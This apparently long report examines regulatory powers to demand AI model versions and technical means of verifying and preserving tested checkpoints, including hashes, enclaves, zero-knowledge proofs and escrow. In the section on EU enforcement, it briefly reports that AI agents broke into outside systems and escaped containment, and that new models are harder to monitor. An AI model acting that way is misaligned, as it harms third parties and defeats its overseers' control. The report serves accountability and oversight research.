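| Requested version | Documents | Access to the model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired snapshot, weights kept | Yes | Probably | Models from before August 2025; cost of restoring old ones |
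| Helpful-only version, weights kept | Probably | Probably, if its scores support a product on sale | The research exemption |
| Deleted checkpoint | Probably | No | Whether the Commission can punish the deletion |

The second and third columns are interpretation, apart from the "No".

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, is the better source for the date. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

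OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside systems. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation, but this ground covers only information gathered under Article 91. The Commission would therefore probably have to point to gaps in the companies' formal replies, not only in the documents they volunteered.

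The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment, and explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The answers to these questions about incidents may not help anyone rerun a published test.

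The EU was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission has publicly described requests for information, but not an access decision under Article 92.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also tested recent models. By September 10, it had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The developers don't seem to have been required to provide this access. In June, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* described ENISA's earlier access to a Mythos model as an offer from Anthropic.

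The AI Office is also still working out how to use its legal powers. In November, it used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to invite experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

### The United States

The US federal government has a lot of influence over model releases but, unlike the EU, no general right to demand a particular version. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that needs the government's goodwill may let officials test a model, but that doesn't mean officials could later insist on seeing an older checkpoint.

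A 2026 executive order reportedly gives the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to 30 days to review a model. That is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. A review before release would give the agencies a candidate version, which the developer might still change. Such a review would not help with a model that customers can no longer get.

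One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy materials such as code, training data and weights on request. If the department kept a copy of a model, it could rerun an evaluation even after the developer had deleted its own copy. The department would also become an attractive target for thieves, who could steal several companies' models at once.

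Mills reports that a later bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Such penalties could enforce a right of access only if a separate provision granted that right.

ARI's own proposal would have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the start. It would apply to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover models that companies use only internally, which would avoid much of the EU's uncertainty about unreleased versions. Private verifiers could take over part of the work later, but the government would keep doing some examinations itself so that it could still reproduce the verifiers' examinations, for which it would need the same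 model version they had tested.

State laws focus on documents. ARI counts three states that require developers to publish safety frameworks, and notes that these laws don't guarantee adequate frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a report for each new frontier model, and notice of serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but none of these requirements lets the state test the model.

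The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both versions deal with documents and incident reports. Even the original, which came closer to making reruns possible, would not have required developers to keep the tested model.

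### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to access a model. In 2024, the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Until Parliament passes a law that grants it access, the institute must rely on agreements with developers.

The institute has no legal right to access, but it has published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The Commission has legal powers and has announced nothing similar. Deep access is therefore possible without a legal right, and having that right does not guarantee a result.

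| Measure | Status | What a government gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | In force | Documents |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The model, subject to conditions |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Documents; outside evaluators get some models |
| US executive order, 2026 | Reported | A model to review, for up to 30 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | The model, including weights |
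| ARI's blueprint | Proposed | The model and documents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed | Documents |
| UK agreements | Voluntary | The model, if the developer agrees |

### The case for compulsory access

The main argument for compelling access is that developers currently provide most of the evidence about their own compliance. In November 2026, a group of organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. The most direct way to check a published score is to rerun the evaluation on the tested version.

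When access is voluntary, developers can also refuse tests they expect to go badly, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was made for that reason or a legitimate one. A regulator with a legal right to access can examine the developer's reason and overrule the refusal.

Testing and inspection also catch different problems. ARI points out that a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer reacting, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran a test. A regulator with a right only to documents can catch only the second problem well.

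The power could be useful even if the Commission rarely exercises it. Developers have a reason to label, keep and accurately describe their checkpoints if they think an evaluation might be rerun. Christoph cites a partial precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission's early cases under that law led to no fines in the first year, but platforms took compliance more seriously once it started asking questions. It is not yet clear whether AI developers will respond the same way.

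### Objections and replies

Giving a regulator access to weights and hosting machines could give thieves another way to steal the model, especially if logging is switched off. The UK institute's 2026 incident showed that public bodies can lose control of a test. But most reruns don't require moving the weights, because the developer can run the exact checkpoint on its own servers and let the Commission send the questions. The EU's rules are weaker on experts who need deeper access. The Commission must assess their security protocols before appointing them, but the regulation sets no specific standard for those protocols. Publishing a minimum standard would make the security objection easier to answer.

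Like other evaluators, the Commission's experts could carry trade secrets between companies. They must commit to confidentiality, and the Commission can end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect secrets. Companies may worry more about the Commission's files. When the Commission is preparing to fine a company, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, including documents submitted by competitors. They may not share the contents with their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a company facing a large fine needs to see the evidence. For a simple rerun, the file may contain only questions, answers and settings, which reveal much less than weights or training methods would.

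The strongest objection at present is regulators' limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit in charge of these powers at 36 people, barely one for each provider that received a request in August. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit can appoint outside experts and borrow expertise from ENISA, and rerunning one fixed test takes far less work than assessing a whole company. But if the office runs a test badly, a developer can dismiss the result, and people may take the office's next result less seriously.

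The first formal requests went out on August 24, and the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on December 6, 104 days later. Those two companies received their requests after the first round, so the delay in their cases was shorter. Still, Google sold Gemini 3.7 Flash for only 56 days, so a developer could release and withdraw a model before an investigation reached the point of deciding on access. A standing request for a list of tested checkpoints would help, as would a duty to deposit those checkpoints.

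If everything a company shares may be used against it, its lawyers may limit what engineers tell the regulator, so some informal openness would probably be lost. But if the Euronews account is correct, the AI Office already lacked documents it needed when it relied on informal cooperation. The structured dialogue lets both sides settle a narrow request before the Commission issues a formal one, and a developer that cooperates then can avoid a broader demand.

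On balance, these objections are stronger reasons for narrow requests and better-funded regulators than for leaving access to the developer's discretion. They are also stronger against demands for copies of the model's weights than against a supervised rerun on the developer's own machines.

### What researchers can do with a regulator's powers

A researcher can't invoke Article 92 or attend an evaluation as an observer, but can apply to be one of the Commission's independent experts when it issues a call. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. An employee who knows that a score came from a different checkpoint could report it through the whistleblower tool.

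A complaint should be specific enough for the office to question the developer under Article 91. The complainant could cite the published score, describe the failed rerun, and explain why the difference is relevant to a systemic risk. The complainant should also ask the office to find out whether the tested checkpoint still exists, because the developer may be free to delete it in the meantime.

Even a successful complaint may produce no public result. Experts must protect confidential information, and members of the scientific panel sign declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The Commission could rerun the test, find an error and require the developer to fix it without releasing the answers. Other researchers would then have to trust the Commission's account of a model they still couldn't test.

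## Proving which version was tested

A developer can prove a lot about the version it tested without sharing the weights or even letting outsiders use the model. The easiest method is to publish a hash of the weights before the test. This leaves several gaps, and the methods that close them take more work or require outsiders to trust someone else.

### Publishing a hash before the test

Suppose a developer is about to test checkpoint F, which consists of two weight files and a settings file. The settings file records the numerical precision, system prompt and reasoning effort, and the developer adds a long random number to it, called a salt. The developer then runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, and hashes the list of digests. The digests in this table are invented and cut to four characters.

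| Item | Digest before the test | Digest if one weight in the second file changes |
|---|---|---|
| First weight file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Second weight file | b209 | 55d3 |
| Settings file with salt | 40fa | 40fa |
| List of the three digests | e81d | 0a96 |

The developer publishes e81d in a dated public log that it can't edit, runs the evaluation, and prints e81d next to the score in the system card. Two years later, an auditor gets the list, recomputes the digests on the developer's machines, and compares the last one with e81d. There is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match shows that the developer had these exact files when it published e81d.

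The salt keeps the settings secret. A settings file may have only a few thousand plausible versions, so without the salt, anyone who saw the list could hash each version until one matched. This wouldn't work for the weights, because nobody can guess billions of them.

Hashing a 400-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes less than seven minutes. A developer could also hash versions it never sells, such as the helpful-only snapshot behind some of the biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1. The digest would be an unambiguous label for the checkpoint, too.

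### What a hash leaves unproved

A digest identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file produced the reported score. The developer could run the test on checkpoint G and publish the result next to the digest of checkpoint F. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning records: "a valid hash alone does not certify execution".

A digest also doesn't show that customers get the same weights. Matching digests prove that two files are the same, but even an honest provider may serve a quantised copy, which has a different digest although it may behave almost identically. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

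A developer could also publish the digests of 20 checkpoints and later cite whichever one suited it. To prevent this, it should announce in advance which digest it will use for each evaluation.

An evaluator who already works inside a company could close the first gap with little extra work. They could compute the digest of the model file, watch the evaluation load that file, and sign a statement saying so. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, who would have to trust that the developer's machines did what they appeared to do.

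### Evaluations inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of encrypted memory that even the machine's operator can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for evaluations. It works in four steps:

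1. The enclave starts from a published software image, and the chip signs a record of that image.
2. The developer checks the record and sends the weights in encrypted form. The auditor sends the questions and test code in the same way, so neither side sees the other's material.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

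Customers could use the same system to verify that the model they are using is the one whose results were published. Before serving a model, the enclave would check that the hash of its weights matched the one in the log, and each reply would come with a signed record of the model and its test score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, quantised to 4 bits on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model at 16 bits on a GPU produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the total overhead to about five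 times, but did not test this.

Quantisation also affected the result. The enclave's version scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9%. The signed record would therefore have been accurate, but for a different version from the one most people would want to check. Schnabl and colleagues suggest having an enclave quantise the weights and sign a record linking the hashes of the original and quantised versions. This would prove where the smaller version came from, but not that it performs as well as the original.

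Outsiders still have to trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has broken the chip's security. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection its H100 GPUs offer, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Physical attacks are a bigger problem here than in ordinary cloud computing, because a developer accused of faking a test may own the building where the chips run. Running the test on several makers' chips would make a false result less likely, but breaking the security of any one chip would then be enough to leak the weights.

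The method also depends on the developer's hardware. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation based on NVIDIA's GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues named another limit, the lack of support for several GPUs at once, which would have ruled out the largest models. Some companies now offer related services. One from Tinfoil, listed in dcolley's personal survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), ties a commitment to the weights to the enclave's record.

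### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on secret numbers gave a certain result, without revealing those numbers. A developer can treat a model's weights as the secret numbers and prove that weights with a published digest produced a particular answer.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To check that C is the product of A and B, choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

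A × (B × r) = C × r.

Computing the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications by the standard method, and checking it takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near 2³¹, a wrong product has at most about one chance in two billion of passing. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, in which the checker never sees the matrices.

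*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply such proofs to a test score. The developer translates the model into equations and generates two keys, one for making proofs and a much smaller one for checking them. It runs the test as usual, makes a proof for each answer, or for each token if the model writes text, and publishes the proofs with the score. Every proof includes the hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produced it. The provider can send replies immediately and prove only the ones customers challenge, which saves a lot of computing.

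*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, which also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then send any audit function, such as one that computes a test score, and the developer returns the result with a proof. Costs started at $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, both small models. ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

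A rerun doesn't require a proof of training, but research on such proofs has also progressed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). For the largest model, proving a 512-token challenge took about 131 seconds, after a one-off commitment that would take roughly half an hour at the reported rate. According to Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* studies properties of the final checkpoint, so it shows less than a step-by-step proof of training.

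### How fast the proofs are now

The 2024 figures are far out of date. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 weights, and one proof took 46 minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which handles a model more than a million times larger. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system.

| System | Largest language model shown | Reported proving time |
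|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion used per token | 71 to 93 times normal processing |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal processing |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | 0.6 billion with a full set of checks | 450 seconds per proof |

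The overheads of FlashProve and Sable aren't directly comparable, because Song compares FlashProve with the time a fast commercial-style set-up takes to read a prompt, while Solberg compares Sable with its own serving program. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a similar range for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times.

Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on a 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes on one H100 and that a home computer can check a proof in 17 seconds. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens.

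FlashProve would suit a multiple-choice test. It processes about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 texts, so a batch of full-length texts takes about 3.7 minutes. Proving 200 answers would take about 33 minutes on one GPU, and checking them one at a time would take a home computer just under an hour.

Longer answers are harder to check. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check the random sampling that most models use to choose words. It would also accept a reply that someone had cut short. Sable checks both the sampling and where the model stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It derives the random choices partly from a number the client supplies, which makes it harder for a provider to try many random seeds and keep the best answer. For 200 requests of 4,096 tokens each, including the prompts, Sable would take about three and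 a half hours on one GPU and cost roughly $13.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which is a serious drawback for closed models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and running a 200-question test 100 times would produce that many. For now, Sable is best suited to open-weight models. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights.

Both systems prove results for a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't always give exactly the same result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. The top token in FlashProve's version differs from the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on scores can be small. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on both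 MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems.

Still, a proof about the whole-number version can't confirm a score from the ordinary one. The developer would have to evaluate the whole-number version and publish that score too. To prove that customers get the tested model, it would also have to serve them the whole-number version.

Song tries to avoid this problem by letting the provider run its normal software and proving random samples of the computation afterwards. The provider's commitment covers hidden system prompts, number formats and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so it describes more of the served model than a hash of the weights would. The guarantee is weaker, though, because with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about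 6.6 times as much work. Song hasn't yet proved that the fastest version of the system keeps everything secret.

Other sampling methods are even faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, on Llama-2-7B, committing to a full record of the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while the older zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference. But each of the new method's proofs covers only selected paths through the model and includes the weights on those paths, so repeated proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights.

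With a full proof, outsiders need to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof. Anthropic and its partners verified FlashProve's protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, but only tested the programs that run it. Proving takes 40 to 90 times the normal amount of computing, so a developer could prove a few important evaluations, but probably not every reply to customers. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

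### Proving that the weights still exist

A proof of retrievability would let outsiders check whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to preserve the weights of its released models. The holder of a file answers random challenges that it could reliably answer only if it still had nearly all of the file. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer adds redundant data to the weight file, so that any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild it.
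2. It hashes every block and publishes a single digest of all the hashes.
3. Each month, a public source of random numbers selects 100 blocks.
4. The developer returns those blocks, along with the hashes that link them to the published digest.

If the developer had lost more than a tenth of the blocks, it might no longer be able to rebuild the file. The chance that it would still have all 100 selected blocks would be less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

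With blocks of 4 kilobytes, this version would reveal about 400 kilobytes of the weights a month, a tiny part of a large model. A developer that objects could use an encrypted copy, but would then also have to keep the key. More complex schemes reveal nothing about the blocks.

Outsiders don't have to take the developer's word that it still has the file, but they do need some assurance about what the file contains. A developer could register a file of zeros and keep it for decades. An auditor would have to confirm once that the file contains the tested model, for example by comparing its digest with the one published before the evaluation.

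The method treats weights like any other data, so it should work for a model of any size. No developer appears to have used it on a frontier model, so there are no measurements of its overhead. Storage is the main continuing cost. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, a two-terabyte copy would cost about $480 a year.

### Why a replay needs deterministic inference

An auditor with access to the weights, perhaps on the developer's own machines, can repeat the computation and compare the answers, which checks a result without a complicated proof. This works best if inference is deterministic, meaning that the same weights, prompt, settings and random seed always give the same output. Inference in commercial systems generally isn't deterministic.

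The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they have the same problem over billions of additions.

The order of those additions can depend on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other customers' requests the provider processes in the same batch. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and every later word may then be different. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, they can also change which parts process the token.

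If an auditor replays a prompt and gets a different answer, they can't easily tell whether rounding or a different checkpoint caused it. Statistical tests on the outputs can help, but they require many answers. With deterministic inference, a single difference would show that the model or set-up had changed.

Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on fairly large models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and got bit-for-bit identical results. They also cite Hawkeye, a program that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. A tool like this could eventually let an auditor replay a test after the original GPUs are gone.

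Making a system deterministic seems to slow it down only modestly. For production training runs, DeepSeek has described the slowdown as minimal, and the AI company Thinking Machines has put it at 5%. The slowdown could be greater for a service like ChatGPT or Claude, where batches change constantly as requests come and go.

An auditor can check a test by replaying only part of it. In the system built by Xia and colleagues, the provider seals its records with hashes before learning which steps the auditor will check. The same procedure would work for an evaluation. Suppose a developer has faked 10 of 200 answers, which could raise its score by up to five percentage points. Replaying 10 randomly chosen answers would give the auditor about a 41% chance of catching at least one fake, and replaying 50 would give about a 95% chance.

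### What developers publish today

No frontier developer appears to publish hashes of its closed models' weights or signed records of its evaluations. System cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI identify the tested versions by name, date, type or stage of training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users can't check whether a response came from the model the developer names. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic hasn't announced that it will use it for Claude.

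According to dcolley, API contracts typically don't tie the model a customer pays for to the weights the provider runs. A log is usually the best evidence a company can now show an auditor, but noze points out that Amazon Bedrock doesn't record requests and responses unless the customer turns logging on.

Unlike other models, open-weight models have files that anyone can download and hash. Hashing the download wouldn't have settled the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta hadn't released the version that earned the high leaderboard score. If Meta had published that version's hash with the score, anyone could have seen that it didn't match the download's, but the hash wouldn't have shown how the two versions differed.

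Developers have little reason to wait for faster proofs before publishing digests. Adding one to every score in a system card takes a few minutes of computing, and developers can use the methods that need more computing for results that determine a model's safeguards. For models they have already tested, they can hash the archived files, but an auditor would have to rely on old logs to connect those files to the published scores.

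## Keeping tested versions in escrow

Rerunning an old test requires the weights of the tested model, and for closed models usually only the developer has them. Under escrow, a third party would hold a copy of each tested version. No frontier developer appears to do this for its closed models, and most proposals for escrow still lack detail.

### The proposals so far

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, makes the most direct proposal in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, a blog post of August 28, 2026. The developer would publish a hash with the name of each deployed snapshot. It would run the system card's tests inside secure hardware, which would keep the complete transcripts. It would then put an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, with an unchangeable schedule for revealing it. Tang suggests revealing a model once public models surpass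 it on every risk that developers track.

Tang doesn't say who would hold the copy, who would pay, or what would happen if the condition were never met. The proposal also covers only the deployed system, so it would have preserved the released o1 but not the near-final checkpoint that produced o1's preparedness scores.

Johnson and Obradovich, who lost access to the model used in their own study, argued earlier for keeping withdrawn commercial models. They want to balance developers' reasonable interest in restricting outdated models against the value of research across versions. According to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, they suggest that the law should not penalise developers for keeping old models available. They also suggest that developers could put a model back into service on request, with users paying for access and monitoring, or that a public body or other third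 party could host many old models and benefit from economies of scale.

The vale.rocks essay doubts that any of this would happen, because companies have little to gain from keeping a model that might embarrass them, demand may be too low to support a host, and a company could refuse a journalist working on an exposé. A commenter on a forum copy of *AI Model History is Being Lost* suggested a central charitable foundation. Low demand is a reasonable concern for a host that keeps every model running, but less so for an escrow holder, which would mostly store files and run a model only when someone had a reason to test it.

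*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of particular models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. For 41.6% of these mentions, the provider had withdrawn the model, or planned to, within two years of the paper's publication. The study used retirement dates from July, before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's shutdown. GPT-4o accounts for 1,318 of the mentions, so the share could now be as high as 56%.

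The study recommends open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible, with the weights archived in a permanent repository alongside the paper. This is the most practical of the proposals because anyone can do it today. However, it doesn't help with closed models, which made up more than three quarters of the mentions.

### What to deposit

The deposit should cover every version behind a published result, even if customers never used it. For some results, this means several versions. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scored nine AI companies on what they disclose, found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports some dangerous-capability scores as the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

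Depositing only the top-scoring snapshot would make the original result look inflated. Suppose four snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2.65 points, as in the invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The highest score will be about 2.7 points too high on average, because it is partly luck. Someone who reran only that snapshot would usually get a lower score and might suspect a fault. With all four snapshots, they could repeat the whole procedure.

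Besides the weights, a useful deposit would contain:

- the code that serves the model, including the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), and a list of the hardware and software it ran on;
- the full test set-up, from the system prompt to the harness, including the filters' own weights and any other model that answered flagged requests;
- the questions and grading code;
- complete transcripts, plus a set of reference answers for checking that a restored copy works.

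A deposit should record the set-up that produced the score, and also the one customers got if it was different. According to *Silent Updates*, for example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

The holder has to check the deposit when it arrives. Otherwise, a developer could deposit the wrong checkpoint by mistake and nobody would notice for years. *Silent Updates* found that none of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they call is the one in the safety report. The holder should load the model, rerun a random sample of the test questions and compare the answers with the original transcripts. Ideally, an evaluator who watched the test would also confirm the hash.

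### Who holds it

The developer could store the deposit on its own premises under an outsider's seal. This doesn't give thieves another place to steal the weights from, but the deposit may not survive the company's bankruptcy. A commercial escrow agent would be more independent. Such agents already hold source code for business customers, who typically get it if the supplier fails, but the agents are used to guarding files worth much less than a frontier model. A public body could last longer and would have legal authority, but it might come under pressure to use the models for other purposes.

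Several parties can share control so that none of them has to be fully trusted. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, gives the encrypted file to one or more holders, and divides the key into five shares. Any three shares recover the key, while two reveal nothing about it. The standard method hides the key *k* in a formula with two random numbers, *a* and *b*:

share number x = k + a × x + b × x², keeping only the remainder after division by a prime.

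As a toy example, take k = 7, a = 3, b = 2 and the prime 11. The first three shares are 1, 10 and 1. Their holders can recover the key by calculating

3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26,

which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 11. With only two shares, every possible key fits equally well. A real system would use a prime far too large for anyone to try all the keys.

The five shareholders might be the developer, a regulator, a university, a commercial agent and a foreign safety institute. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing its share over ten years, the chance that fewer than three shares survive is about 0.9%. A thief with an independent 10% chance of stealing each share would also have about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three. Real failures are less independent. One government might control two of the holders, for instance, or all five might use the same faulty software.

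Splitting the key protects a stored model, but somebody has to decrypt the weights to run it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt and run them. Each use might require joint approval from several parties. Model locking is meant to stop unauthorised releases, but it would also suit escrow. Every chip used in training would need this feature, so it is a longer-term option.

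### Who may run it, and when

Revealing a model to the public is a much bigger step than letting someone test it. Most disputes about a score require only a supervised rerun, which needn't wait until the model is obsolete. A workable procedure might be:

1. The applicant names the published score, the version's hash and the test to repeat.
2. The holder checks the applicant's qualifications and gives the developer 30 days to object.
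3. A panel independent of the developer decides, and publishes its reasons if it refuses.
4. An approved host restores the model, compares its output with the reference answers, and runs the test.
5. The applicant gets the scores, and any answers that are safe to share. The host deletes its working copy.

The developer shouldn't have a veto. A regulator with legal power to demand a model should be able to start the procedure at the third step. If the developer goes bankrupt, or there is evidence that it has deleted its own copy, someone else should become responsible for the deposit, but neither event should by itself make the model public.

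OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, has shown that the host doesn't need to see either side's secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A secure enclave held both the model and a sensitive biological dataset. The institute couldn't copy the model, Anthropic couldn't read the dataset, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. Once the model and dataset were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

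"Double Blind Evals" (August 2026) describes a similar run on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Its thirty authors know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An escrow scheme that let evaluators take copies would therefore require access that developers have apparently never granted for this purpose, while supervised runs require much less.

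### How long to keep it and how to keep it working

A sensible minimum is to keep each version for ten years after its last date of sale, the same period that the EU's code of practice sets for documents. For a version never sold, the period could start when the related product is withdrawn. The holder would then review each deposit when its period ends and release, keep or destroy it. A helpful-only version might never be suitable for public release.

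The holder can keep the files intact fairly easily by copying them to new disks and checking their hashes, but running the model in 2036 is harder. The original serving code may depend on a particular GPU and on software that its maker no longer supports. The holder could keep a few old machines, but parts fail and a large model needs many GPUs. Moving the model to newer hardware changes how its calculations are rounded, so some answers will differ even when the weights are the same.

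The developer can make a deposited model easier to restore by including a second, simpler program that runs it slowly but without special hardware. The holder should restore a sample of deposits every year and fix problems while engineers who know the code are still around. It should also agree with the developer in advance on how far a restored copy may differ from the reference answers. Otherwise, either side could blame the restoration for a result it doesn't like.

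### What it would cost

Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and publishes results from four versions of each, which makes 48 deposits a year, and each version takes up 2 terabytes. Amazon's long-standing list price for standard storage in its main US region is $0.023 per gigabyte a month.

| What the holder stores | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 2,000 × $0.023 × 12 | $552 |
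| 48 versions | 48 × $552 | $26,496 |
| 48 versions, three copies of each | 3 × $26,496 | $79,488 |
| Ten years of deposits, three copies of each | 10 × $79,488 | $794,880 |

Even the last figure is less than 1% of the $100 million in annual training spending that would bring a company under ARI's proposal. Archive storage is cheaper. Amazon has listed its cheapest tier at about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte a month, or roughly $24 a year for one version, although retrieving the files takes hours.

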